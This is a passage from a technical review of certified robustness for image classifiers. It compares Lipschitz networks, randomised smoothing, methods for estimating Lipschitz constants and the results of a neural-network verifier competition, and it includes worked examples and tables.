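The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. LipNeXt's accuracy on these pictures is about seven points lower, but it certifies just over half of them to a radius of 0.42, which is below the usual L2 benchmark limit of 0.5.

On ImageNet the loss of accuracy is much larger and depends on the radius used in training. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for a radius of 1, it certified 22.4% of pictures at that radius, but accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped to 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%, with 18.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A perturbation of length 1 could change a single colour value by the full 255 steps, or a thousand values by 8 steps each.

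Hu and colleagues present LipNeXt as evidence that Lipschitz networks now improve with size, as other networks do. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At radius 0.14, however, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a percentage point, although it has 2 billion weights and BRONet has 86 million. BRONet also trained on 2 million extra images from an image generator, while LipNeXt used none.

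Generated pictures also matter a good deal on CIFAR-10. Both networks in the table used them. Without them, BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 0.42 is 42.5%, and enlarging LipNeXt lowered its certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3% because the larger network overfitted. The highest certified accuracy at this radius without generated pictures is 49.0%, from a 2022 network with only 71.6% ordinary accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so the amount of data needed grows quickly.

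Certified accuracy means little without the ordinary accuracy beside it. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that always gives the same answer, so every correct prediction is certified at every radius. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images, this classifier would have 10% certified accuracy at any radius.

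The main drawback of these networks is that they take longer to train. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies the idea to finding objects in pictures, reports that its detector takes about twice as long to train as the standard one but runs no slower once trained. On the harder of its test sets, it performs worse than the standard detector on unaltered pictures. In *LiST* (2026), Lipschitz networks needed about 2,200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data to converge.

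### Training for the verifier

Another way to build in the guarantee, without fixing a constant, is to train a network that is easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, do this for L∞ with a method called AD-CERT. One part of their loss uses interval bounds to limit the worst score that any input in the ball could produce. The other trains the network's outputs on adversarial examples to match those that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on the unaltered images. After training, they run α,β-CROWN on the network.

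Interval bounds work best here even though they are the loosest bounds that verifiers use. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that with tighter relaxations, the loss changes more abruptly and is harder to minimise. Training on interval bounds also pushes the network towards weights for which those bounds are fairly tight.

The figures for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 show what provability costs:

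| Network | Unaltered pictures | Correct under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

Measured by attacks, the teacher is more robust than AD-CERT, but the verifier could not prove the teacher's robustness on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Ten pictures is a small sample, but for AD-CERT the verifier proved robustness on nearly every picture that the attacks had failed on. Making AD-CERT easier to verify lowered its ordinary accuracy by almost twenty points.

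SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network designed for L∞, does better than AD-CERT at this limit. At the smaller limit of 2/255, AD-CERT does better, with 65.08% proved compared with 56.94% for SortNet. Neither approach comes near the 75.28% that the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison keeps under standard attacks at 8/255.

### Averaging over noise

All these methods need control over the training of the whole network. Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier, which its users call the base classifier, and wraps it in a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier's answer as the label that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every entry of the input. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, they prove that the smoothed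 classifier's label cannot change within the L2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The worst case behind the formula is a base classifier with a single straight boundary. If the boundary is 0.64 from the input, which is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, 90% of the noisy copies fall on the near side. Moving the input to the boundary makes the vote even, and moving it past the boundary changes the label. Cohen and colleagues prove that no base classifier with the same vote shares can do worse, so the formula gives the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify.

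This is the margin certificate in different units. Brau and colleagues recall a result that Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, however erratic the base classifier is. In the example, each of the two transformed scores can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the margin of 2.56 can shrink by at most 4 per unit, which gives a certified radius of 2.56/4 = 0.64. (The divisor is 2/σ rather than √2/σ because the bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole list of scores.) Averaging over noise bounds the Lipschitz constant here, as orthogonal matrices do in LipNeXt.

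This approach gives up certainty, because nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate them, using 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to put a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius is wrong. If the limit isn't above one half, the program abstains. Certifying an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Sun, Mao and Vechev later cut the number of copies to 10,000, and a CIFAR-10 picture still took 14 seconds.

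Hu and colleagues object that any chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that reducing the chance would take many more samples. But the same samples can give a much lower chance of error with only a slightly smaller radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A with σ = 0.5, allowing a 0.1% chance of error gives a radius of about 0.632, and allowing one in a million gives about 0.628. Computing time is a better objection, since it has also kept most tests to 1,000 pictures or fewer.

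A subtler weakness is that the theorem covers only an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker may bring the vote close to even. The ideal classifier still gives the right label there, but a program that counts a limited number of copies may abstain, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

Smoothing nonetheless certifies far more of ImageNet at radius 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports recent figures, including those for a version that removes most of the noise with an image generator before applying an off-the-shelf classifier.

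| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Certified at radius 1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certain |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% | 99.9% per picture |
| Smoothing with noise removal, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 99.9% per picture |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 48.0% | 99.9% per picture |

Even the smoothed classifier from 2019 is well ahead of the largest Lipschitz network. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. Smoothing with noise removal, at σ = 0.25, certifies 57.0% of pictures at radius 0.5 and labels 86.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42 and labels 92.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

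Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level σ for each input. A fixed σ forces a compromise, because more noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. With little noise, accuracy stays high but the radius is capped, since even 10,000 unanimous votes certify only about 3.2σ. The proof still works with a varying σ if the choice stays constant throughout the certified ball, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add. The method takes 60% more time than plain smoothing. Its advantage is that one classifier covers a range of radii, though at radius 1 on ImageNet a fixed σ of 0.5 does better. At large radii it can also do worse than a constant classifier. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 8.8% of inputs at radius 1.75, while always answering "ship" would score 10%.

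### Whose radius it is

A LipNeXt certificate applies only to LipNeXt, so someone who already uses a ResNet-56 has to replace it to benefit. If they instead apply the margin formula to the ResNet-56 with an estimated Lipschitz constant, the guarantee is conditional on the estimate, as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) makes explicit.

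Smoothing also replaces the original classifier, but this is easier to overlook because the original network still runs inside the new one. For example, a base classifier on a line might answer A everywhere except between 0.010 and 0.011, where it answers B. At the input 0, its maximum safe radius is 0.01. With σ = 0.5, fewer than one in a thousand noisy copies of that input land in the B interval, and the formula certifies the smoothed classifier to a radius of about 1.58. That certificate does not apply to the base classifier, which an attacker can still fool with a change of about 0.01 if anyone uses it without the vote over noisy copies.

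| Approach | Classifier that the result describes | Can the user keep the original? |
|---|---|---|
| The game | The one supplied | Yes |
| Verifiers | The one supplied | Yes |
| Lipschitz networks and AD-CERT | A newly trained network | No |
| Randomised smoothing | The vote over noisy copies | Only as a component |

Replacing an ordinary network with one that has a built-in guarantee appeals to someone who is free to choose a classifier, because an ordinary network may have no large safe radius, however good the verifier. An inspector assessing a network already in use cannot replace it, and neither can a researcher who wants to know how fragile a particular network is. They need to measure the network they have, and the game's lower bounds require a Lipschitz constant, which they must find because the network was not designed to have a known one.

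## Can a usable Lipschitz constant be known?

Every guarantee from the game depends on a Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues allow a loose constant, which they write is easy to compute. The tools they name for finding better ones also include Fast-Lip (a companion of FastLin) and DeepGO. *Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from the Perspective of Lipschitz Calculus* (Zühlke and Kudenko, 2025) surveys the wider field. According to Brau and colleagues, that survey is mostly about estimating the constant of networks that were not designed to have a known one. The game deals with networks of this kind.

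### How loose is too loose

For ordinary pictures, there is a limit to how loose a useful constant can be. Each entry has 256 brightness levels, so the pictures form a grid with spacing 1/255, or about 0.004. If a large constant forces τ below this spacing, the game has more points to check than there are pictures in the ball. Checking every picture would then take less work and need no constant.

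For a handwritten digit under the L2 norm, a grid point passes the game's margin test if its margin is at least 14τ times the sum of two classes' constants. DeepGame's scores are probabilities, so the margin is never more than 1. At τ = 1/255, a point can pass only if the two constants sum to at most about 18, or less where the network is not completely confident.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest bound is the product of the layers' constants. For linear layers under L2, these constants are called spectral norms.

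The two-neuron network has margin 0.1 + a − b, where a and b both equal relu(x). Its first layer maps x to (x, x), which has a Lipschitz constant of √2. ReLU has a constant of 1, and the last step, which subtracts b from a, has a constant of √2 because its weights (1, −1) have length √2. The product of these constants is 2, so the certified radius is 0.1/2 = 0.05. But the margin is always 0.1, so its true constant is 0.

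The product is too large because it would be right only if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Here the first layer's output points along (1, 1), while the last step responds most to (1, −1), which is at a right angle. SeqLip, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, takes such angles into account and lowers the bound from 2 to 1. The bound can't be lower because the ReLU step may pass one neuron and block the other, which would leave half of the signal.

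The excess multiplies over many layers. If the layers' main directions were random and unrelated, each junction in a wide network would reduce the bound by a factor of about π. The plain product for ten layers would then be too large by a factor of about 30,000 (π⁹). This is only a rough indication, because the layers of a trained network are related.

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, raise the bound further. Luo and colleagues bound the constant of such a block by 1 plus the constant of its learned part. ResNet-56 has 27 of these blocks. If every learned part had a constant of 1, the product of the blocks' bounds would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million. The margin of 10.2 that ResNet-56 had on one CIFAR-10 picture would then certify a radius of about 0.00000005.

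The constants of the activation functions matter too. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a constant of 1/2 and the sigmoid 1/4, where earlier papers had used 1. Using 1 only made those bounds looser. But GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13. Multiplying only the weight norms assumes that constant is 1, so the resulting bound may be too small, by a factor of up to 3.4 after ten layers.

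### Norms that come out too low

Computing the spectral norm of a large matrix exactly is slow, so most programs use the power method. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transpose, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, and the program returns the factor by which the matrix stretches it.

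That number is the stretch of one particular vector, whereas the norm is the largest stretch of any vector. The estimate can therefore approach the norm but never exceed it. Luo and colleagues call the result an upper-bound estimate of the norm, but until the method has fully converged, the estimate is too low, which is the unsafe direction for an error.

Convergence is slow when the two largest stretch factors are close together. Suppose a matrix stretches one axis by 2 and the other by 1.9, and the starting vector is (0.1, 0.995), which points almost along the second axis. After one round the estimate is 1.90, about 5% too low. The same error in each of 20 layers would reduce the product of the estimates to 36% of its correct value and make the certified radius 2.8 times as large as it should be.

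In an ordinary network, the product probably overestimates the Lipschitz constant by enough to make up for an error of this size. It may not in a network built to have a known constant, where the product is meant to be close to the true value. A similar calculation gives an upper bound on the norm, apart from rounding. It squares WᵀW three times to get (WᵀW)⁸, adds up the diagonal and takes the sixteenth root, which here is 2.05.

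### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), bounds the whole network at once. It compares two arbitrary inputs. In the two-neuron network, let Δx be the difference between the inputs, and Δa and Δb the resulting differences in the neurons. ReLU's slope is never below 0 or above 1, so Δa has the same sign as Δx and is no larger. Hence Δa(Δx − Δa) is never negative, and the same is true for b. Now

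Δx² = (Δa − Δb)² + 2Δa(Δx − Δa) + 2Δb(Δx − Δb) + (Δx − Δa − Δb)²,

as one can check by multiplying out. No term on the right is negative, so (Δa − Δb)² is at most Δx². The margin therefore changes by at most the change in x, and its constant is at most 1.

LipSDP finds such identities automatically. It gives each neuron's inequality an adjustable multiplier (here 2 for both) and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which some quadratic expression must never become negative, and standard solvers exist for it.

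The bound is half the product of the norms, but it still isn't 0. Each inequality concerns one neuron, so together they allow Δa = Δx with Δb = 0, a combination the real network can never produce. The method also scales badly because its matrix has a row for every input entry and hidden neuron. For the largest classifier that Deng and colleagues verified, which has 34,688 neurons, the matrix would have more than a billion entries, though many would be zero.

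### Constants for a single ball

A global Lipschitz constant must bound the slope everywhere, but a certificate only needs a bound inside one ball. Fast-Lip computes a local constant of this kind for ReLU networks. It first uses bound propagation to find each neuron's range over the ball, which shows whether the neuron is always active, always inactive or undecided. For each input entry, it adds up the effects of the always-active neurons. It then adds either all the positive or all the negative effects of the undecided ones, whichever gives the steeper slope.

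In the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, both neurons of the example are always active. Their effects, 1 and −1, cancel, so Fast-Lip finds the true constant of 0 and certifies the whole ball. Around x = 0, both neurons are undecided and the bound is 1. Small balls therefore tend to give better constants, but each constant is valid only inside its ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of the ball's radius and the margin divided by the constant.

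Fast-Lip is an awkward source of a Lipschitz constant for the game because the neuron ranges it needs are also the main ingredient of FastLin's direct bound on the margin. A user who has those ranges has already done most of the work for a proof that needs no grid. DeepGO has the same drawback because, as Wu and colleagues note, it can itself bound the safe radius from above and below and improve both bounds over time.

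### Exact constants and their difficulty

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses mixed-integer programming to compute the exact Lipschitz constant on a given region for the L1 and L∞ norms. Its method, LipMIP, uses a binary variable to record whether each neuron is active, much as a verifier does, but it maximises the network's slope instead of searching for a misclassified input. The worst-case running time is exponential, though solvers usually finish much sooner.

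The program is exact for networks in "general position", which roughly means that the boundaries where neurons switch phase do not coincide. The two-neuron network is not in general position because both neurons switch at x = 0. There, the program may give one neuron a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 0, so it would return 1.

Replacing a = relu(x) with a = relu(x − 0.001) fixes this. The margin now falls from 0.1 to 0.099 as x rises from 0 to 0.001, and stays flat everywhere else. Its true Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, because the slope on that stretch is −1. The certified radius is then 0.1, although no input changes the label. So even a Lipschitz constant that is known exactly can give a poor certificate, because it depends only on the steepest slope and not on how short the stretch with that slope is.

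Luo and colleagues note that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Approximating it is hard too, because a fast method for doing so would quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, where a statement is a variable or its negation. The question is whether any choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Give each variable an input entry xᵢ between 0 and 1, and consider the network

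relu(½ − Σ relu(1 − sⱼ) − Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)),

where sⱼ adds up the three statements in clause j, counting a negated variable as 1 − xᵢ. ReLU units can also compute the minimum. If some choice satisfies the formula, the network outputs ½ there and 0 at the point where every entry is ½, so its constant is positive.

If no choice satisfies the formula, the output is 0 everywhere. Rounding any input to the nearest choice of true and false gives a choice that violates some clause, so that clause's sum sⱼ at the original input is at most the total rounding distance. That distance is also the second sum, so the two sums add up to at least 1, which is more than ½.

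The constant is therefore 0 exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method that always estimated the constant to within some fixed factor, however large, would return 0 in exactly those cases. It would then solve 3-SAT quickly and so prove P = NP, which remains an open question. This argument concerns the worst case, and the constant of a particular trained network may be much easier to estimate.

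### Sampling, and the dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER, from 2018, avoids the hard computation by sampling. It draws many batches of random points from the ball, computes the slope of the margin at each point, and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. These slopes should follow one of a few known distributions. CLEVER fits the reverse Weibull distribution, the only one of them with a maximum, and takes that maximum as the local constant. The score is the margin divided by this constant. The method works on large networks, but as Luo and colleagues point out, its score is not a formal certificate.

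A network with one input and three ReLU neurons shows how sampling can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Its margin is 0.1 everywhere except in a notch between 0.2499 and 0.2501, where it drops to −0.1 and comes back up, with slopes of −2,000 and 2,000. The notch takes up one part in 3,000 of the ball of radius 0.3 around x = 0, so 1,000 random points have a 72% chance of all missing it. If they do, every sampled slope is 0 and so is the estimated constant, which suggests that no change within the ball can alter the label, even though the label changes just before x = 0.25. More samples would find this notch, but in two dimensions a square pit of the same width fills only one part in nine million, and images have thousands of dimensions.

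Ian Goodfellow raised a related objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), arguing that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound and that CLEVER fails in the same circumstances as many attacks. Some networks have slopes that are uninformative almost everywhere. If a network rounds its inputs first, for instance, its output is flat at nearly every point and changes only in jumps, so CLEVER reports high robustness even if the next drop is very close.

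CLEVER's developers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They proposed replacing the slope of a rounding step with the slope of a smooth substitute, a technique attackers also use, and reported that this made the score usable on networks with such steps.

The reply deals with staircase functions whose cause the tester knows. A staircase function also has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and lies outside the theory behind CLEVER. But the notch network is an ordinary ReLU network with a Lipschitz constant of 2,000, and it has no rounding step to replace. The reply therefore doesn't refute Goodfellow's general point that CLEVER can overstate robustness without any sign of it in the output.

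Underestimating the Lipschitz constant is worse for the game than using a loose upper bound. With τ = 0.1, every grid point in the notch example has a margin of 0.1. If the user supplies a constant of 1, all of them pass the margin test and the game reports a false proof, which further search on that grid cannot correct. If the user supplies 10,000, the test fails and the game needs a finer grid, which takes more time but does not produce a false proof.

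For the margin of the original two-neuron network near x = 0, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Constant | Certified radius | Can the constant be too low? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2 | 0.05 | Only if the norms are, as with the power method |
| LipSDP | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Fast-Lip | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| LipMIP | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| CLEVER | 0 | No limit | Yes |
| True value | 0 | No limit | – |

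CLEVER is the only method that gets the right answer here, and it does so by the same reasoning that fails on the notch.

### Does every network with bounded inputs have a constant?

Some networks with bounded inputs have no Lipschitz constant, although Wicker and colleagues state that every such network is Lipschitz and Wu and colleagues repeat the claim. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without limit near 0, so a network with a square-root layer can lack a Lipschitz constant there. A network that rounds its inputs can also lack one.

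The layers they list in support of the claim are fully connected, convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid and softmax. All of these are Lipschitz with or without bounded inputs, so the claim is true for the networks they tested.

Bounded inputs do matter for dot-product attention. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. It computes the weights by applying softmax to the tokens' dot products. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim et al., 2020) proves that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant under any of the usual norms.

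A small example shows why: let the tokens be the single numbers 0, s and −s, with all the layer's own weights equal to 1. The first token's output is the plain average of the three, 0. Raising that token slightly shifts the attention weights towards s and away from −s, and the output rises at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It grows with the spread of the other tokens, which has no limit.

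Attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, because limiting the length of the token vectors also limits the slope. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as minor because real inputs are always bounded. That reasonably settles whether a constant exists, but the game also requires a small one.

Luo and colleagues quote a bound by Castin and colleagues on the Lipschitz constant of one layer. With 197 tokens, a common number for vision transformers, and weight matrices with norms of at most 1, the bound is about 54 if no token vector is longer than 1. It rises to about 4,900 if token vectors may have length 10. An older bound in the same review gives 15 million for the first case, so the newer one is a great improvement. But the constants of successive layers still multiply, and twelve layers at 54 each give about 7 × 10²⁰. By comparison,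 the grid for a handwritten digit already needed two constants that add up to no more than 18.

### What a black box cannot reveal

Wicker and colleagues call their method "black-box", meaning that it uses only the network's outputs. Wu and colleagues make a similar claim about their method, which, unlike a verifier such as Reluplex, "only needs to know the Lipschitz constant".

Querying a black-box network can give a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, but not an upper bound. Two inputs with different scores show that the network is at least as steep as the difference in score divided by the distance between them. But after any finite number of queries, there is always another network that gives the same answers at all the queried inputs and changes arbitrarily steeply somewhere between them. Black-box access is therefore enough to search for adversarial examples, but not for the guarantees,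 unless someone with access to the weights provides the constant.

A company could realistically keep its weights secret but compute and publish a single Lipschitz constant, which an outsider could use to run the game on any picture. If the company instead ran a verifier and published a radius for each picture, the outsider would have to trust a new number every time. Publishing a constant works best for networks built to have a known one, although the outsider still has to trust that the company built the network that way.

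### Settling the question for one network

Whether a network has a usable Lipschitz constant depends on the radius being certified. ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on its CIFAR-10 picture, and that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Certifying a radius of 0.05 by dividing the margin by a constant requires showing that the margin changes by at most 10.2/0.05, or 204, per unit of distance within that radius.

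Two computations can decide whether a Lipschitz constant can certify the radius in a single step. The first computes a guaranteed upper bound on the local constant, for example with Fast-Lip. If the bound is 204 or less, it certifies the radius without a grid. The second searches for steep slopes inside the ball. If it finds a slope above 204, no valid constant can certify the radius in a single step.

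If the upper bound is above 204 and the steepest slope found is below 204, we don't know whether the true constant exceeds 204. Dividing the ball into smaller regions and bounding the constant in each would narrow the gap, because more neurons stay in one phase within a smaller region. This also helps when the search has found a slope above 204, since a steep slope is acceptable where the margin is still large. In both cases, the user needs the weights and is doing branch and bound, as a verifier does.

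## Do the upper and lower bounds meet on realistic networks?

Even with a valid Lipschitz constant, the game measures robustness only if its upper and lower bounds are close. Wu and colleagues report both bounds on the maximum safe radius of one image, a handwritten "4". Tree search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, while A* gave a lower bound of 0.012, so the upper bound is about 237 times the lower one.

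Turning eight pixels from black to white is a change of about 2.83, while 0.012 is a change of three brightness levels, out of 255, in a single pixel. The safe radius could therefore be anywhere between an invisible change and an obvious one. The network is not unusually difficult: it has seven layers with weights and labels 99.36% of test digits correctly. Progress was also slow. Each round of tree search typically took minutes, and each round of A* took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown.

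### What the lower bound of 0.012 is worth

Wu and colleagues do not state the grid spacing τ or the Lipschitz constants for this run, and the meaning of the lower bound depends on both. If τ was 0.012 or more, the original image is the only grid point closer than 0.012, so the search had nothing to rule out. If τ was one brightness level, or 1/255, an image with any nine pixels changed by one level each is still within 0.012 of the original. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose those nine pixels, and A* could have covered them only by using its estimates to skip nearly all of them.

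In both cases the search covers only grid points. To cover the inputs between them, the repaired argument subtracts half the diagonal of a grid cell, 14τ for a digit, from the radius. A positive radius remains only if every grid point within 14τ of the original passes the margin test. Those points include every picture that differs from the original by one step in up to 196 pixels, because 14² = 196. There are at least 10¹⁹⁰ such pictures whatever the value of τ, so no spacing makes a uniform grid practical for a digit.

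The figure of 0.012 may still be correct. A single evaluation of the network guarantees a radius equal to the original image's margin divided by the sum of two Lipschitz constants. If the network is nearly certain of its label, the margin is close to 1, and constants that add up to 83 or less would guarantee 0.012. The search would then have added nothing to the guarantee.

### More pixels, wider gap

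Wu and colleagues also tested how the gap between the bounds depends on the number of pixels that may change. They split the same digit into ten features, first let the search change only two of them, and then added the others step by step. Every run had 10 rounds of tree search and 1,000 rounds of A*. The gap widened as they added features.

Some of this widening may be avoidable. An adversarial example that changes only two features is still valid when all ten may change, so a program that keeps its best earlier example never has to raise its upper bound. The lower bound may still have to fall, because a proof about two features does not cover changes to the other eight.

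Larger images also need a finer grid. Even if the theorem of Wu and colleagues held as stated, it would leave an error of half a cell's diagonal, which grows with the square root of the number of entries in the image.

| Picture | Entries | L2 error at τ = 1/255 | Steps per entry for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 0.055 | 140 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 277 |
| Traffic-light picture | 37,632 | 0.38 | 970 |
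| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 0.76 | 1,940 |

An ordinary image file has 255 steps per entry. In L2, an error of 0.1 requires a finer grid than that for images the size of CIFAR-10's or larger. In L∞, the error is τ/2 for images of any size, so five steps per entry are enough. But for a 784-pixel digit image, that still gives 6⁷⁸⁴ grid points, or about 10⁶¹⁰.

### Strong attacks, no lower bounds

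The game-based programs have worked much better as attacks. In the traffic-light test, SafeCV needed to change fewer than five of 37,632 entries on average. In one picture, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light as green with 90% confidence. Such a result is conclusive because anyone can check it by running the network on the altered picture. But the test includes no lower bounds.

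The comparison of DeepGame with other attacks has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues took the first 1,000 images of each test set, kept those the network labelled correctly, and gave every program ten minutes per image. The table shows the average number of pixels changed and the average time taken.

| Program | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
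| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

L0-TRE narrowly beat DeepGame on CIFAR-10 and was about twenty times faster there. The settings may have helped DeepGame somewhat. Wu and colleagues limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found misclassified inputs closer to the originals. JSMA, an older gradient-based attack, had to produce particular wrong labels, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

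None of these distances has a guarantee, because the game's theory does not cover L0 and DeepGame used the version of A* with inflated estimates. FocusBranch, the verifier for changed pixels, could measure how far such averages are from the exact radii, but its developers tested it on other networks.

### What verifiers decide

Verifiers have a much larger public record, mainly because their developers hold an annual competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 round, which had seven tools. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. Each case has a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark add up to at most six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 16 regular benchmarks scores 100. Nine extended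 benchmarks do not count towards the ranking.

For most cases, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports an error must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another, so they published a second set of scores with a tolerance of one millionth.

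| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Wrong or unsupported answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 437 |

The scores with tolerance are more informative. Without the tolerance, NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 benchmark by reporting 190 of the 200 cases as safe. But α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples in 29 of the same 200 cases, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. With the tolerance, the organisers judged 19 of NNV's answers wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

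α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of the 2,699 regular cases, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. All 124 cases that it left open involved image classifiers. The table shows how much the results varied between benchmarks, and its last two rows come from the extended track.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Weights | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
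| Sentence safety | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 99.1% |
| Digits and small photographs | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 180 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | Did not enter |

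The number of weights does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every VGG16 case, although some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change. It did not decide more than a third of the transformer cases, even though those networks are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16.

These shares probably underestimate how often α,β-CROWN would succeed on random pictures at the same radii, because its developers, who proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, removed pictures that a simpler method could already prove safe. However, the radii are small, with each entry allowed to change by one brightness level in the transformer cases. Teams also see the benchmarks beforehand and can tune their tools. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, scheduled the next round's results for 24–25 July 2026, so the best tools may since have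 improved on these figures.

Each decided case shows only whether the safe radius is above or below one chosen value, so measuring the radius takes several queries. But proofs and attacks can give very close bounds when the network is trained for verification, as the results for AD-CERT showed.

### A tool that samples

SobolBox, which finished last, is the entrant most like the game's upper-bound search, because it treats the network as a black box. It uses a Sobol sequence to spread test points evenly over the permitted inputs. It then improves the most extreme points by local optimisation and checks the outputs against the property. If it finds no violation, it can report the case as safe, although its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound.

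SobolBox worked well on networks with few inputs. It decided all 32 cases of a benchmark with two inputs and all 60 cases of one with four. On the aircraft benchmark, which has five inputs, it gave 161 correct answers and one wrong one.

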